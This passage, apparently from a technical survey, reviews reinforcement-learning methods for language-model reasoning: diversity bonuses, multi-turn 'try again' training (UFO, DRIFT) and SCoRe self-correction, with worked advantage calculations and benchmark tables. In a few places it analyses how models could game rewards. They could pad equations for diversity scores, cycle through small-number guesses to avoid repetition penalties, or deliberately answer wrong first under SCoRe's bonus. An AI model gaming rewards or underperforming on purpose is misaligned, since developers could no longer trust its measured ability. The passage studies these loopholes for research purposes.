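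A program can count answers like these cheaply. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that their Llama and Qwen models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even over many samples. Their history version keeps a count N of how often each answer to a question has come up during training, and adds a multiple of this bonus to the advantage:

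min(1, 1/√N) − b₀

When b₀ is 0.5, the bonus is positive until the model has given an answer four times and negative after that. The batch version uses only the current group and subtracts the number of other rollouts with the same answer, divided by the group size.

Suppose a group of eight on the circle problem contains two correct answers and six wrong ones, with these earlier counts:

| Answer | Rollouts in the group | Count in training | GRPO advantage | History bonus | Batch penalty |
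|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (correct) | 2 | 16 | +1.73 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| 9 | 4 | 100 | −0.58 | −0.40 | −0.375 |
| 41 | 1 | 4 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 | +0.50 | 0 |

Neither version takes correctness into account, and the largest history bonus here goes to a wrong answer. The two versions also don't distinguish between different methods of reaching 50. Outcome-based exploration therefore mainly widens the search on questions the model hasn't solved. On unsolved questions, Song and colleagues counted an average of 4.8 different answers per group of eight after ordinary GRPO and 5.4 after training with the batch penalty. On solved questions, the average was 2.3 for both models.

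The method has two safeguards. The update leaves out the tokens of the final answer, so the model can't earn the bonus just by changing the number at the end. The method also switches the bonus off when every rollout in a group is correct, because it would otherwise push the model away from an answer it has mastered.

The plain history bonus, with b₀ at 0, helped Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B solve more of the training questions but didn't reliably improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it led the models to revisit answers already known to be wrong. Subtracting b₀ improved pass@k at most values of k up to 32, averaged over three runs. By the end of training, though, this version's pass@k was no better than GRPO's in some settings for k of 8 or more. A model can earn the history bonus by giving one rarely seen answer eight times in a row, which adds no variety within a group.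 Models trained with the batch penalty solved fewer training questions but kept a higher pass@k at large k.

### Counting wording and equations

DIVER, by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, compares the reasoning instead of the answer. It has two measures. Textual diversity is one minus a rollout's average overlap in short word sequences with the other rollouts. Equational diversity is the share of a rollout's equations that appear in no other rollout in the group. With d as the chosen measure, the reward is

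r + λ × min(d, 0.65) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

where λ starts at 0.1 and shrinks during training.

Suppose four rollouts are correct and four are wrong. Three of the correct ones contain the same five equations, and the fourth has one of those and four that appear nowhere else. The fourth has an equational diversity of 0.8, which the cap reduces to 0.65, so its reward is 1.065, while the other correct ones get 1. The advantages are about +1.10 for the unusual solution, +0.97 for the other correct ones and −1.00 for the wrong ones, so the bonus has little effect.

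In a group of only the four correct rollouts, the bonus alone determines the update. The unusual solution gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, whether λ is 0.1 or 0.01. This probably helps explain why Hu and colleagues saw little change in test scores across different values of λ. It also means shrinking λ late in training doesn't have the effect they intended on questions the model always solves.

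The DIVER paper compares its method with a GRPO variant that loosens the clipping to encourage exploration. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DIVER raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.7% to 43.1%, and pass@32 from 67.6% to 70.5%. On four other models, accuracy rose by 1.3 to 1.7 points. With 1,024 attempts on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 80.0% of the problems, the GRPO model 76.7% and the DIVER model 86.7%. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so DIVER solved only two more problems than the base model and three more than the GRPO model. The paper's pass@k results outside mathematics are less useful because the figures for the base model and GRPO are identical at every k, apparently through a copying error.

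Whether DIVER rewards different ideas or different surface features is harder to establish. A program finds the equations by looking for mathematical notation, so a model could raise its score by adding irrelevant equations or rewriting familiar ones. Hu and colleagues checked their measures against similarity scores from two neural networks and found that all four ranked the training methods almost identically. That supports the measures as rough indicators. But the same comparison has an awkward result:

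| Training | Textual diversity | Equational diversity | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with looser clipping | 0.805 | 0.575 | 40.7% | 57.4% |
| DIVER | 0.702 | 0.477 | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Entropy control | 0.549 | 0.294 | 41.8% | 58.0% |
| Pass@k training | 0.441 | 0.200 | 41.5% | 56.3% |

The method that gave no reward for variety had the most varied responses and the lowest accuracy, so a high variety score isn't a sign of good reasoning. Much of that variety may have been among wrong answers, since the measures covered all responses.

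Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that their bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof relies on potential-based shaping, which rewards step-by-step changes in some quantity so that the rewards cancel over a whole episode. In DIVER they don't cancel, because the final response keeps a bonus equal to its own diversity. The more unusual of two correct responses earns a higher reward, so the bonus does change which policies are best, as it probably must to encourage diversity.

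### Varied errors

DIVER rewards variety only in correct rollouts. To test this restriction, Hu and colleagues also tried rewarding variety in all rollouts, or only in wrong ones. Both versions made responses much longer, since the model could get a larger bonus by rambling, and test performance fell sharply. Adding a length penalty kept the responses short but didn't restore accuracy.

GRPO's normalisation is a likely explanation. When all eight rollouts are wrong, their rewards differ only in the bonus, so on the hardest questions the model is trained purely to write unusual text.

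In May 2026, however, Liu and colleagues reported that training more often improved accuracy on questions where the model's wrong answers had been more varied beforehand. They sorted questions into quarters by this variety, and the pattern held both among all questions the model sometimes got wrong and among those it had never solved. They also checked that different wrong answers reflect different reasoning. On 94% of the problems they examined, two rollouts were more likely to share a basic logical mistake if they gave the same wrong answer than if they gave different ones.

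Their method, EDAS, adjusts the penalties for wrong answers. Let p be an answer's share of the wrong rollouts, H the average of −ln p over those rollouts, n the number of wrong rollouts and S the average size of their advantages. A wrong rollout's advantage changes by

0.4 × S × (−ln p − H)/ln n

In the group from the circle problem, the four rollouts that answered 9 fall from −0.58 to −0.64, and the two with rarer answers rise to −0.46. If all six wrong rollouts had given the same answer, a separate rule would have lowered each to −0.69.

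The findings on EDAS and on the failed versions of DIVER are compatible because the methods differ. EDAS only reduces the penalty for rare errors, and a limit on the adjustment keeps every wrong answer's advantage negative. When all rollouts for a question are wrong, S is zero and EDAS changes nothing, so it can't dominate the update on such questions. It also counts final answers, so the model gains nothing by writing more.

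The finding about learning is also only a correlation. A model whose guesses vary more may favor any particular mistake less strongly, which would make it easier to correct. Rewarding it for varying its guesses on other questions wouldn't necessarily make those questions easier to learn.

EDAS raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 47.8% to 54.1% for Qwen3-8B trained with DAPO, the GRPO variant that replaces unanimous groups. With ordinary GRPO, which keeps those groups even though EDAS has no effect on them, accuracy rose only from 36.8% to 38.4%. The gain with DAPO varied widely between models and was 1.9 points for Qwen3-4B but 9.9 for its base version.

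### Counting solution strategies

Neither final answers nor equations capture what a mathematician would call a different solution. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, have a language model sort the rollouts for each question by their high-level strategy, ignoring superficial differences. Training then gives more weight to correct rollouts whose strategy is rare in the group. In the simplest form, it divides the advantage by the number of rollouts that share the strategy:

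A′ = A/f

Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, three by factoring and one by a geometric argument. GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of +1, so factoring gets three times as much total reinforcement. Dividing each advantage by the number of correct rollouts that use the same method gives each factoring rollout +0.33 and the geometric one +1, so the two methods get equal totals. Factoring then no longer gets more reinforcement because it was sampled more often, which is what causes the drift towards a single method.

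Hu, Wang and colleagues report higher pass@k in mathematics, physics and medicine without a loss in pass@1. Their method also makes it harder to earn a reward by adding equations or changing the wording. But it reintroduces a learned judge, which requires more computation and makes errors, the two problems that led DeepSeek-AI to avoid one. If the judge mistakes a reworded argument for a new strategy, training will reward the rewording.

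### Favouring unlikely correct responses

A cheaper option is to use the probability that the model itself gave each response. Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization, by Lochab and colleagues, aims for equal probability on every correct solution. With Z as the total probability of a correct answer, q as the policy's distribution over correct answers and u as the uniform distribution over them, it maximises

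log Z − τ × KL(u ‖ q)

In practice, it redistributes GRPO's advantages among the n correct rollouts in a group. Each rollout's weight is

w = (1 − τ)/n + τ × (its 1/q)/(sum of 1/q over the correct rollouts)

and its advantage is n × w times the usual one.

Suppose a group of eight rollouts has four correct ones, three using method A (probability 60%) and one using method B (20%). At τ = 0.2, the value Lochab and colleagues used, each A rollout's advantage falls from +1 to +0.93 and B's rises to +1.20. A's total is still 2.8 against B's 1.2, so A's lead keeps growing, but a fifth more slowly. The redistribution also stops once every rollout is correct, because there are then no advantages to redistribute. So although the formula's only optimum is equal shares, the version they trained with only slows the collapse.

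This example treats each method as a single response, but a language model can write method A in many ways, and the probability of each full response depends heavily on its length and wording. Unless the developer corrects for length, nearly all of the extra weight may go to the longest or most oddly worded correct response.

These are the averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column is for a rival method that adds an entropy-based bonus to the advantages:

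| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, Uniform-Correct | pass@64, GRPO | pass@64, Uniform-Correct | pass@64, entropy-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 72.4% |

Pass@64 improved by 3.5 to 4.8 points, while pass@1 fell by two points on the smallest model and by almost nothing on the others. The best-known result is on the 2024 AIME, where the distilled 7-billion-parameter model's pass@64 rose from 70% to 80%. That is three more problems out of 30, and the entropy-based method also reached 80%. Raising τ to 0.5 on the smallest model lowered average pass@64 below GRPO's.

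Some of the gain at pass@64 could come from finding solutions short enough to fit the length limit. Lochab and colleagues cut off the distilled models' responses at 3,072 tokens, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 27.7% on the 2024 AIME after GRPO. The same starting model scored 49.3% after GRPO in Hu and colleagues' experiments, which allowed 8,192 tokens. The two setups differed in other ways too, but many of the failures under the shorter limit were probably unfinished answers.

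Differential smoothing, by Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, treats correct and wrong responses in opposite ways. It changes the advantage A of a response y to

- A − γₚ log π(y) if the answer is correct, and
- A + γₙ log π(y) if it is wrong.

Since the logarithm of a probability is negative, the first line adds a bonus to correct responses and the second adds a penalty to wrong ones, both larger for less likely responses. On an arithmetic task, Gai and colleagues set γₚ to 0.03 and γₙ to 0.01. In a group with two correct rollouts out of eight, a correct response with a log-probability of −20 would go from +1.73 to +2.33, and one at −60 would go to +3.53. Wrong responses with the same log-probabilities would go from −0.58 to −0.78 and −1.18. As with the Uniform-Correct penalty, the formula can favour long correct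 answers over short ones because longer responses tend to have lower probabilities.

The penalty for unlikely errors and EDAS, which is gentler on rare errors, measure different things, because an unusually worded response can still end in a common wrong answer. But the reasons behind them conflict. Gai and colleagues argue that variety among errors only lowers accuracy, while Liu and colleagues want to keep it as a source of new attempts. Both report gains, but they used different models and training data, so their results don't settle the disagreement.

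Across several models and five mathematics benchmarks, differential smoothing improved pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points over GRPO and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7. It needed about 16 samples to match GRPO's pass@64. Gai and colleagues also compared both methods with the base model at up to 8,192 attempts:

| Attempts | GRPO minus base | Differential smoothing minus base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 16 | +7.5 | +7.4 |
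| 128 | +10.3 | +9.8 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

GRPO fell behind the base model between 2,048 and 3,072 attempts, while differential smoothing stayed ahead of the base model throughout. However, between 16 and 128 attempts, differential smoothing was no better than GRPO, despite the claim of consistent improvement.

Gai and colleagues also found that the number of correct solutions helps to predict when more variety is useful. They counted the unique correct solutions per problem in four tasks and measured how an ordinary entropy bonus changed pass@8. The bonus lowered pass@8 by 9.0 points on logic puzzles with 1.5 solutions each and by 6.0 points on mathematics problems with 3.7. It raised pass@8 by 1.0 and 3.4 points on two versions of an arithmetic game with 6.5 and 15.7 solutions, respectively. Four tasks are a small sample, but the pattern makes sense, since spreading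 probability is more likely to hit a correct solution when there are many.

### Changing the objective instead

Other methods change how strongly the model learns from each rollout or question, rather than adding a bonus for variety. Zhu and colleagues split the correctness reward into two parts, reinforcing correct rollouts and suppressing wrong ones, and trained models on each part alone. Reinforcing only correct rollouts raised pass@1 but reduced pass@k at large k. Suppressing only wrong ones improved on the base model at every k up to 256, and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO. They therefore recommend keeping both parts but giving correct rollouts a tenth of the weight.

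This result is surprising because, with unlimited rollouts, training on successes and training on errors would have identical gradients. The probabilities of all answers to a question add up to 1, so raising the total probability of correct answers lowers that of wrong ones by the same amount. The difference must come largely from sampling. When all eight rollouts are correct, training on successes reinforces whichever methods happened to come up, and repeated updates of this kind cause drift. Training on errors does nothing in that case, so it avoids one cause of collapse, but it cannot bring back a method that has already disappeared.

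Pass@k training makes success in k attempts the objective. One version, by Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, considers every set of k rollouts within a group and rewards a set if any member is correct. A correct rollout then gets extra credit only for sets in which it is the sole success. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) take a related approach in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (MaxRL). They maximise the logarithm of the chance of success, which gives the gradient

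∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

MaxRL trains for pass@k at every k at once, with less weight on larger k. In practice, it divides the centred rewards by the group's mean reward instead of their standard deviation.

The table gives the difference in credit between a correct and a wrong rollout in a group of eight. Only the pattern within each column matters, since the learning rate can make up for differences in scale.

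| Correct rollouts | GRPO | pass@4 training | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.02 | 0.57 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 2.31 | 0.29 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.03 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 3.02 | 0 | 1.14 |

Both alternatives shift learning towards hard questions. Pass@4 training stops learning from a question once five of eight rollouts are correct, because any four rollouts must then include a success. MaxRL still learns something from the question until all eight are correct. But neither distinguishes method A from method B on the same question, since every correct rollout in a group gets the same credit. They can preserve variety only indirectly, by training less on questions the model already solves.

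Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues report that MaxRL models needed up to 20 times fewer samples than GRPO models to reach the same success rate. The evidence on pass@k training is mixed. In Lochab and colleagues' experiments, it lowered pass@1 by 4.7 to 6.7 points and raised pass@64 by only 0.2 to 3.1 points. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, it instead raised pass@1 by 0.8 points and lowered pass@32 by 1.9 points relative to GRPO. Gai and colleagues found a small gain at pass@64, a loss at pass@1 and a complete collapse on an arithmetic game.

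### Tests by other researchers, and equal compute

Such disagreements suggest that a method's results depend heavily on who runs it and with what settings. In October 2026, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, compared four methods that encourage variety among the current model's rollouts. One of them, the unlikeliness reward, favours improbable correct responses, much as differential smoothing does. These are the averages over six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-0.5B:

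| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 44.2% |
| GRPO | 24.8% | 45.4% |
| Unlikeliness reward | 16.4% | 40.9% |
| R1-Zero-Div | 5.3% | 18.9% |
| DQO | 14.7% | 29.8% |
| DPH-RL | 24.0% | 45.1% |
| Replay of stored solutions | 24.9% | 46.9% |

All four did worse than GRPO on both measures, and three did worse than no training at all. But the model was very small, with half a billion parameters, and Li and colleagues didn't test DIVER, EDAS, the Uniform-Correct penalty or differential smoothing. Model size clearly matters for at least one method. R1-Zero-Div nearly destroyed the smaller model's performance, but a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.6 points higher with it than with GRPO at pass@1 and 1.1 points lower at pass@8.

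No bonus can reward a solution that the model never samples during training. Their own method, in the last row of the table, addresses this limitation. Before training, it samples 128 responses per question from the base model and stores a varied selection of the correct ones. Whenever a stored solution becomes less likely than it was at the start of training, the method trains the model to imitate it. It beats GRPO by only 0.1 points on pass@1 and 1.5 on pass@8. It also needed 960,000 extra responses for its 7,500 training questions, so a fairer comparison would give GRPO the same number of extra rollouts.

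Most bonuses add little computation by comparison. The Uniform-Correct penalty has almost no effect on training time. Training for 350 steps took 29.8 hours with DIVER and 28.5 with GRPO. Hu and colleagues also trained both methods with four rollouts per question instead of eight. DIVER reached 41.3% with four, slightly above GRPO's 40.7% with eight. This is the best sign that the bonus helps in a way that more sampling would not, but the margin is small enough that a second run could reverse it.

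In another of their experiments, they used no bonus. They sampled 16 rollouts per question and trained one model on the eight most varied and another on the eight least varied, using equal compute. The model trained on the more varied rollouts scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on other subjects. Variety in the training data seems to help even without a bonus, at least compared with deliberate uniformity.

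The bonus experiments with numerical results quoted above all used models of about eight billion parameters or fewer, and nearly all were in mathematics. Stronger models, like the hosted ones that d'Aliberti and colleagues tested, would produce mostly unanimous groups on questions of this kind. A small bonus inside GRPO's normalisation would then determine most updates, and the Uniform-Correct penalty would have almost nothing to redistribute.

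## Rewards for fewer attempts and for not repeating an answer

The rewards for variety above compare answers that a model samples separately. In a conversation, a user can ask again after a wrong answer, and the model then generates its next attempt with the failed one in context. Researchers call each attempt in such an episode a turn. A retry can help only if it produces an effective answer, meaning one the model has not already given in that episode.

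### How often models repeat a rejected answer

Training only on correctness seems to make models worse at changing a wrong answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a model on single attempts and then gave it five turns per question. On about 70% of the questions it failed, it gave the same wrong answer all five times. In a puzzle about the numerical values of letters, for example, it answered 4 and repeated the same reasoning and answer each time it was asked to try again.

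They also measured the share of effective answers in public models, before and after other developers had trained them with reinforcement learning:

| Algorithm | Model size (parameters) | Effective answers before | Effective answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 32 billion | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| PPO | 7 billion | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| Dr. GRPO | 1.5 billion | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| GRPO | 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 24.3% |

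The small models already repeated themselves often before this training. The share fell by 5.9 to 22.6 points, but the algorithms ran on different models and data, so we can't tell from the table which algorithm does the most harm.

One explanation follows from the way correctness-only training concentrates probability on a few answers. Suppose a model draws every answer to a question from the same distribution q, whatever the user says in between. The chance that two of its answers match is the collision probability,

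Σ q(y)² ≥ e^(−H)

where H is the entropy of q. The lower the entropy, the higher the guaranteed rate of repetition. (The left-hand side is one minus the diversity measure that d'Aliberti and colleagues used, applied to all answers instead of only the correct ones.)

If a model puts 90% of its probability on one wrong answer and 1% on each of ten others, two sampled answers match 81% of the time, and the bound guarantees a match at least 57% of the time. All five sampled answers are the most likely one 59% of the time. For that to happen 70% of the time, the most likely answer would need a probability of about 93%.

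The calculation assumes that the model ignores the feedback, so it shows only that a concentrated distribution is enough to cause repetition in such a model. It doesn't explain why a model that can read its rejected answer fails to avoid repeating it. Having that answer in the conversation could even make a repeat more likely, since language models tend to copy text they have just seen.

### Training with "try again"

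To address this, Liu, Wang and colleagues include retries in training. They call their method Unary Feedback as Observation (UFO) because the model gets only one kind of feedback. After a wrong answer, the program adds a short message such as "try again" to the conversation, and the model answers again with access to the question and all its earlier attempts. The episode ends when the model answers correctly or runs out of turns. The method can use any set of questions with stored answers, so nobody has to write hints or collect real conversations.

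In one example, the model has to add up all positive whole numbers n for which (n + 18)/n is a whole number. It first gives two of the divisors of 18, then lists all six, and on the third turn adds them to get 39.

The reward has two parts besides correctness. Let t be the turn of the correct answer, T the number of turns used and E the number of effective answers. Then

reward = γᵗ − λ(1 − E/T)

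and the γᵗ term is zero if the model never succeeds. The decay factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes early success worth more. With γ at 0.5, a correct answer earns 0.5 on the first turn, 0.25 on the second and about 0.03 on the fifth. The other term is the repetition penalty, whose weight λ the developer chooses. A small further penalty applies to malformed answers.

### What the two terms encourage

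Without decay, a model can do better by guessing often than by thinking carefully. Compare two policies with five turns available. One gives a careful answer that is right 80% of the time but gains nothing from retrying. The other makes up to five independent guesses, each with a 30% chance of being right. These are their expected rewards, leaving out the repetition penalty:

| Reward for success | One careful answer | Up to five guesses |
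|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Linear decay (1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Exponential decay, γ = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

Either form of decay reverses the ranking. In this example, any γ below about 0.97 is enough, so 0.5 favors early success far more strongly than necessary. Such strong decay is a drawback on hard questions. A success on the fifth turn earns only a sixteenth as much as one on the first, so the model gains little from a solution it can find only after several failures.

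Five identical wrong answers incur a repetition penalty of 0.8λ, while five different wrong answers incur none. An answer that the checker has rejected can't succeed later in the episode, so repeating it already wastes a turn under a multi-turn correctness reward. The penalty matters most on questions the model never solves, because correctness alone gives every episode on them a reward of 0. Only the penalty then distinguishes episodes with five different answers from episodes that repeat one answer five times.

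However, the penalty compares only final answers, so it doesn't distinguish a new idea from a new number. A model that answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn avoids the whole penalty, and may also earn the reward for success if the correct answer is a small whole number. Repeating a faulty method with a new arithmetic mistake also counts as a new attempt.

### What the training achieved

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and PPO, with 200 updates on competition-style problems from MetaMathQA. The following figures are success rates within five turns:

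| Test | No reinforcement learning | Single-turn training | UFO with five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMathQA | 52.3% | 79.7% | 88.5% |
| TheoremQA (university-level theorems) | 28.3% | 32.0% | 40.8% |
| HotpotQA | 7.8% | 19.5% | 26.6% |
| MMLU | 75.2% | 66.8% | 85.2% |

Liu, Wang and colleagues report a success rate up to 14% higher than with single-turn training. That was the largest gain across tests at 21 points during training. When they compared each kind of training at its peak, the relative improvement was a little over 6%. Allowing ten turns in training instead of five brought no significant further gain.

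They later repeated the comparison with five models with one to seven billion parameters, and success on MetaMathQA rose by 5.5 to 10.9 points. These models are all small. A much stronger model would solve most such problems on its first turn, so it is unclear how much it could gain.

Training on HotpotQA gave less consistent results. UFO raised success on HotpotQA itself from 38.3% to 44.2% but lowered success on TheoremQA from 31.8% to 29.2%. The paper's text reports the TheoremQA result as a gain of 0.9 points, which contradicts its own table.

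The decay had a separate, smaller effect. Constant, linear and exponential rewards led to similar success rates, but the model trained with exponential decay needed about 10% fewer attempts per question. This fits the decay's purpose, which is to reduce attempts without changing which questions the model eventually solves.

The share of effective answers rose from 79.7% to 92.8% during training, according to the *UFO* project's website. The model could have achieved this by solving more questions on the first turn, without getting better at changing its answers. An episode solved on the first turn contains one answer and no repeats, so it counts as 100% effective. Suppose a model solves half the questions on the first turn and averages 60% effective answers on the rest, for an overall average of 80%. If training raises first-turn success to 75% and changes nothing else, the average becomes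 90%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues do not report a run without the repetition penalty in any of their accounts of the work. Their comparisons test the number of turns, the feedback and the form of decay, so we can attribute the gain in success only to the training procedure as a whole and cannot tell how much of it the penalty caused.

The paper's tests of the feedback are more informative. A model given the "try again" message in both training and testing had a peak success rate over 8% higher than one given a blank message. The exact wording of the message made little difference. The paper reports a benefit even when the message appeared only in training, but its website reports none.

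*The Past Is Not Past* (2026) applies a similar idea over a longer period. It proposes subtracting λc(y) from the reward, where c(y) reflects how often an error has recurred during training. This penalizes errors that the model keeps making in separate rollouts, so it resembles the answer counts of Song and colleagues more than a penalty for ignoring a user. A model could repeat itself five times in one conversation without having made that error before that conversation.

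### Does practice at retrying help the first answer?

A method that improves retries may not be worth using if it makes the first answer worse. In the July 2025 paper, models trained with several turns did better even when tested with only one turn. *Let's Try Again*, a workshop version of the same work, claims only that UFO preserves single-turn performance.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, found that it got worse. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, the school-level word problems, and compared single-turn training with three multi-turn versions:

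- a reward of 1 for eventual success, with updates to every response in the episode
- the same reward, with updates only to the last response
- a reward of 1/log₂(t + 1) for success on turn t, with updates to every response

The last of these gives a reward of 1 on the first turn, 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third, so it falls much more slowly than a reward that halves each turn. None of the versions penalised repeating an answer.

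With eight turns allowed, multi-turn training had no clear advantage over single-turn training. On independent attempts, the multi-turn models were less accurate, though the decaying reward narrowed the gap. This may be because, as the earlier arithmetic shows, a constant reward is the same for success on the eighth turn as on the first, which gives the model little incentive to get the first answer right.

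Liu, Song and colleagues use pass@8 to measure independent attempts, but they set the sampling temperature to 0, at which a model normally gives the same response every time. Their pass@8 is therefore close to single-attempt accuracy. On that reading, the single-turn model gained almost nothing from seven extra turns with feedback, as expected of a model that repeats its answers. The multi-turn models gained from the extra turns, but only enough to catch up with the single-turn model.

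They also object to how Liu, Wang and colleagues measured their main result. The single-turn baseline answered five times independently, while the UFO model was given its earlier failed answers. That information is an advantage regardless of training. A fair comparison would give both models the same feedback during testing.

Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, made such a comparison. They trained two models on mathematics and gave every model up to five turns, with the same message after each error. The average success rates were as follows:

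| Model and test questions | Single-turn PPO | UFO | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 44.6% | 48.5% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | 57.9% | 71.8% | 71.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 37.5% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 65.7% | 72.3% | 70.1% |

UFO was still ahead in the fairer test, but in mathematics its advantage shrank to 3.9 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. The model trained with single-turn PPO could hardly correct its answers after the first turn. Question difficulty may explain some of the disagreement with Liu, Song and colleagues, since a model that solves most of GSM8K on the first attempt has few errors left to correct.

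DRIFT uses almost the same reward as UFO but trains with less compute. It samples episodes once from the original model, gives each a weight proportional to e^(R/β), where R is the reward, and fine-tunes the model to imitate the final answers with those weights. Imitating only the final answer avoids teaching the model the errors that came before it. Since the method never samples new episodes, it can't reinforce a strategy that doesn't appear in the original samples.

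Mu and colleagues also varied γ and found that smaller values led the model to solve problems in fewer turns. They measured the share of eventually solved problems that the model had solved by a given turn. That share can rise either because the model solves more problems early or because it gives up on problems it would have solved late, so it doesn't show whether strong decay makes the model solve fewer hard questions.

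### Success by elimination

The table above shows much larger gains on multiple-choice questions than in mathematics, even though all the training was in mathematics. Mu and colleagues attribute part of this difference to UFO suppressing repetition so well that a model can find the right option by eliminating the others, without knowing the answer. They saw this particularly with Llama.

MMLU has four options per question, and Liu, Wang and colleagues allowed five attempts, which they acknowledge guarantees success in theory. A model that guessed at random without repeating an answer would score 100%. One that guessed at random each time, regardless of its earlier answers, would score 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76.3%. The untrained model scored 75.2% and the single-turn model 66.8%, both lower than random guessing with repeats. The rise to 85.2% with UFO is good evidence that the model repeated itself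 less, but very little evidence that it knew more.

The same check applies to GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions. In Mu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen scored 45.1% within five turns after single-turn PPO, 71.2% with UFO and 72.7% with DRIFT. All three scores are below the 76.3% that random guessing would achieve in five turns.

If the reward were constant, a model that found the answer by eliminating options would earn full reward. With γ at 0.5, random elimination among four options earns 0.23 on average, while a model that is right 80% of the time on its first turn and then eliminates at random earns 0.43. The decay therefore rewards getting the answer right early, which the repetition penalty alone does not. Reporting success rates after one turn and after five would help readers distinguish first-turn accuracy from success through elimination.

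### Rewarding improvement between attempts

SCoRe, an older method, addresses a harder case, where nobody tells the model whether its first answer was wrong. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to look for errors in its own solution and rewrite it if necessary. On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, this request lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%, because the model changed many more answers from correct to incorrect than from incorrect to correct.

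Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts taught the model to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged, rather than to correct itself. Kumar and colleagues point out that this policy can score as well on the training questions as one that corrects errors, so the reward doesn't favor correction.

Their method has two stages. The opening stage trains the second attempt while a strong penalty keeps the first close to the original model's, so that the model gets practice at revising realistic errors. The next stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the second,

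α(r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. With α at 2, the totals over both attempts are:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Total without bonus | Total with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Correct | 1 | 3 |
| Correct | Correct | 2 | 2 |
| Correct | Wrong | 1 | −1 |

The bonus rewards correcting a wrong answer and heavily penalises changing a correct answer to a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1, which makes a wrong answer followed by a right one worth more than two right ones. A model that maximised the total reward could therefore score higher by getting the first attempt wrong on purpose. Their results show no sign of this, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

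| Training | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Single-turn only | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| SCoRe without the opening stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

This comparison isolates the effect of the added reward, which the UFO experiments did not do. The bonus accounts for 1.8 points of second-attempt accuracy, or nine problems out of 500, and the opening stage accounts for three points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the full method raised accuracy from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second.

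Most of the improvement on MATH came from the model changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The share of all problems where this happened on the second attempt fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share where it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. Kumar and colleagues note that the model also had fewer wrong first answers to correct. It corrected 14.5% of them, up from 9.5%.

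UFO doesn't train this kind of restraint, because "try again" always follows a wrong answer in training. A model that learns to change its answer whenever it sees the message may also drop a correct answer when a user wrongly doubts it. SCoRe's training includes that case but covers only two attempts. Mu and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-3B, using a message that did reveal each error. Averaged over all six tests, single-turn PPO scored 51.2%, SCoRe 57.4% and UFO 60.2%, although SCoRe had trained with two turns and UFO with five.

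### Fewer tool calls

Many models now work as agents that call tools, such as a search engine or a program interpreter, before they answer. Each call takes time and may cost money, but a reward based only on correctness is the same whether the agent makes two calls or twelve. Agents can also repeat a faulty request after it fails.

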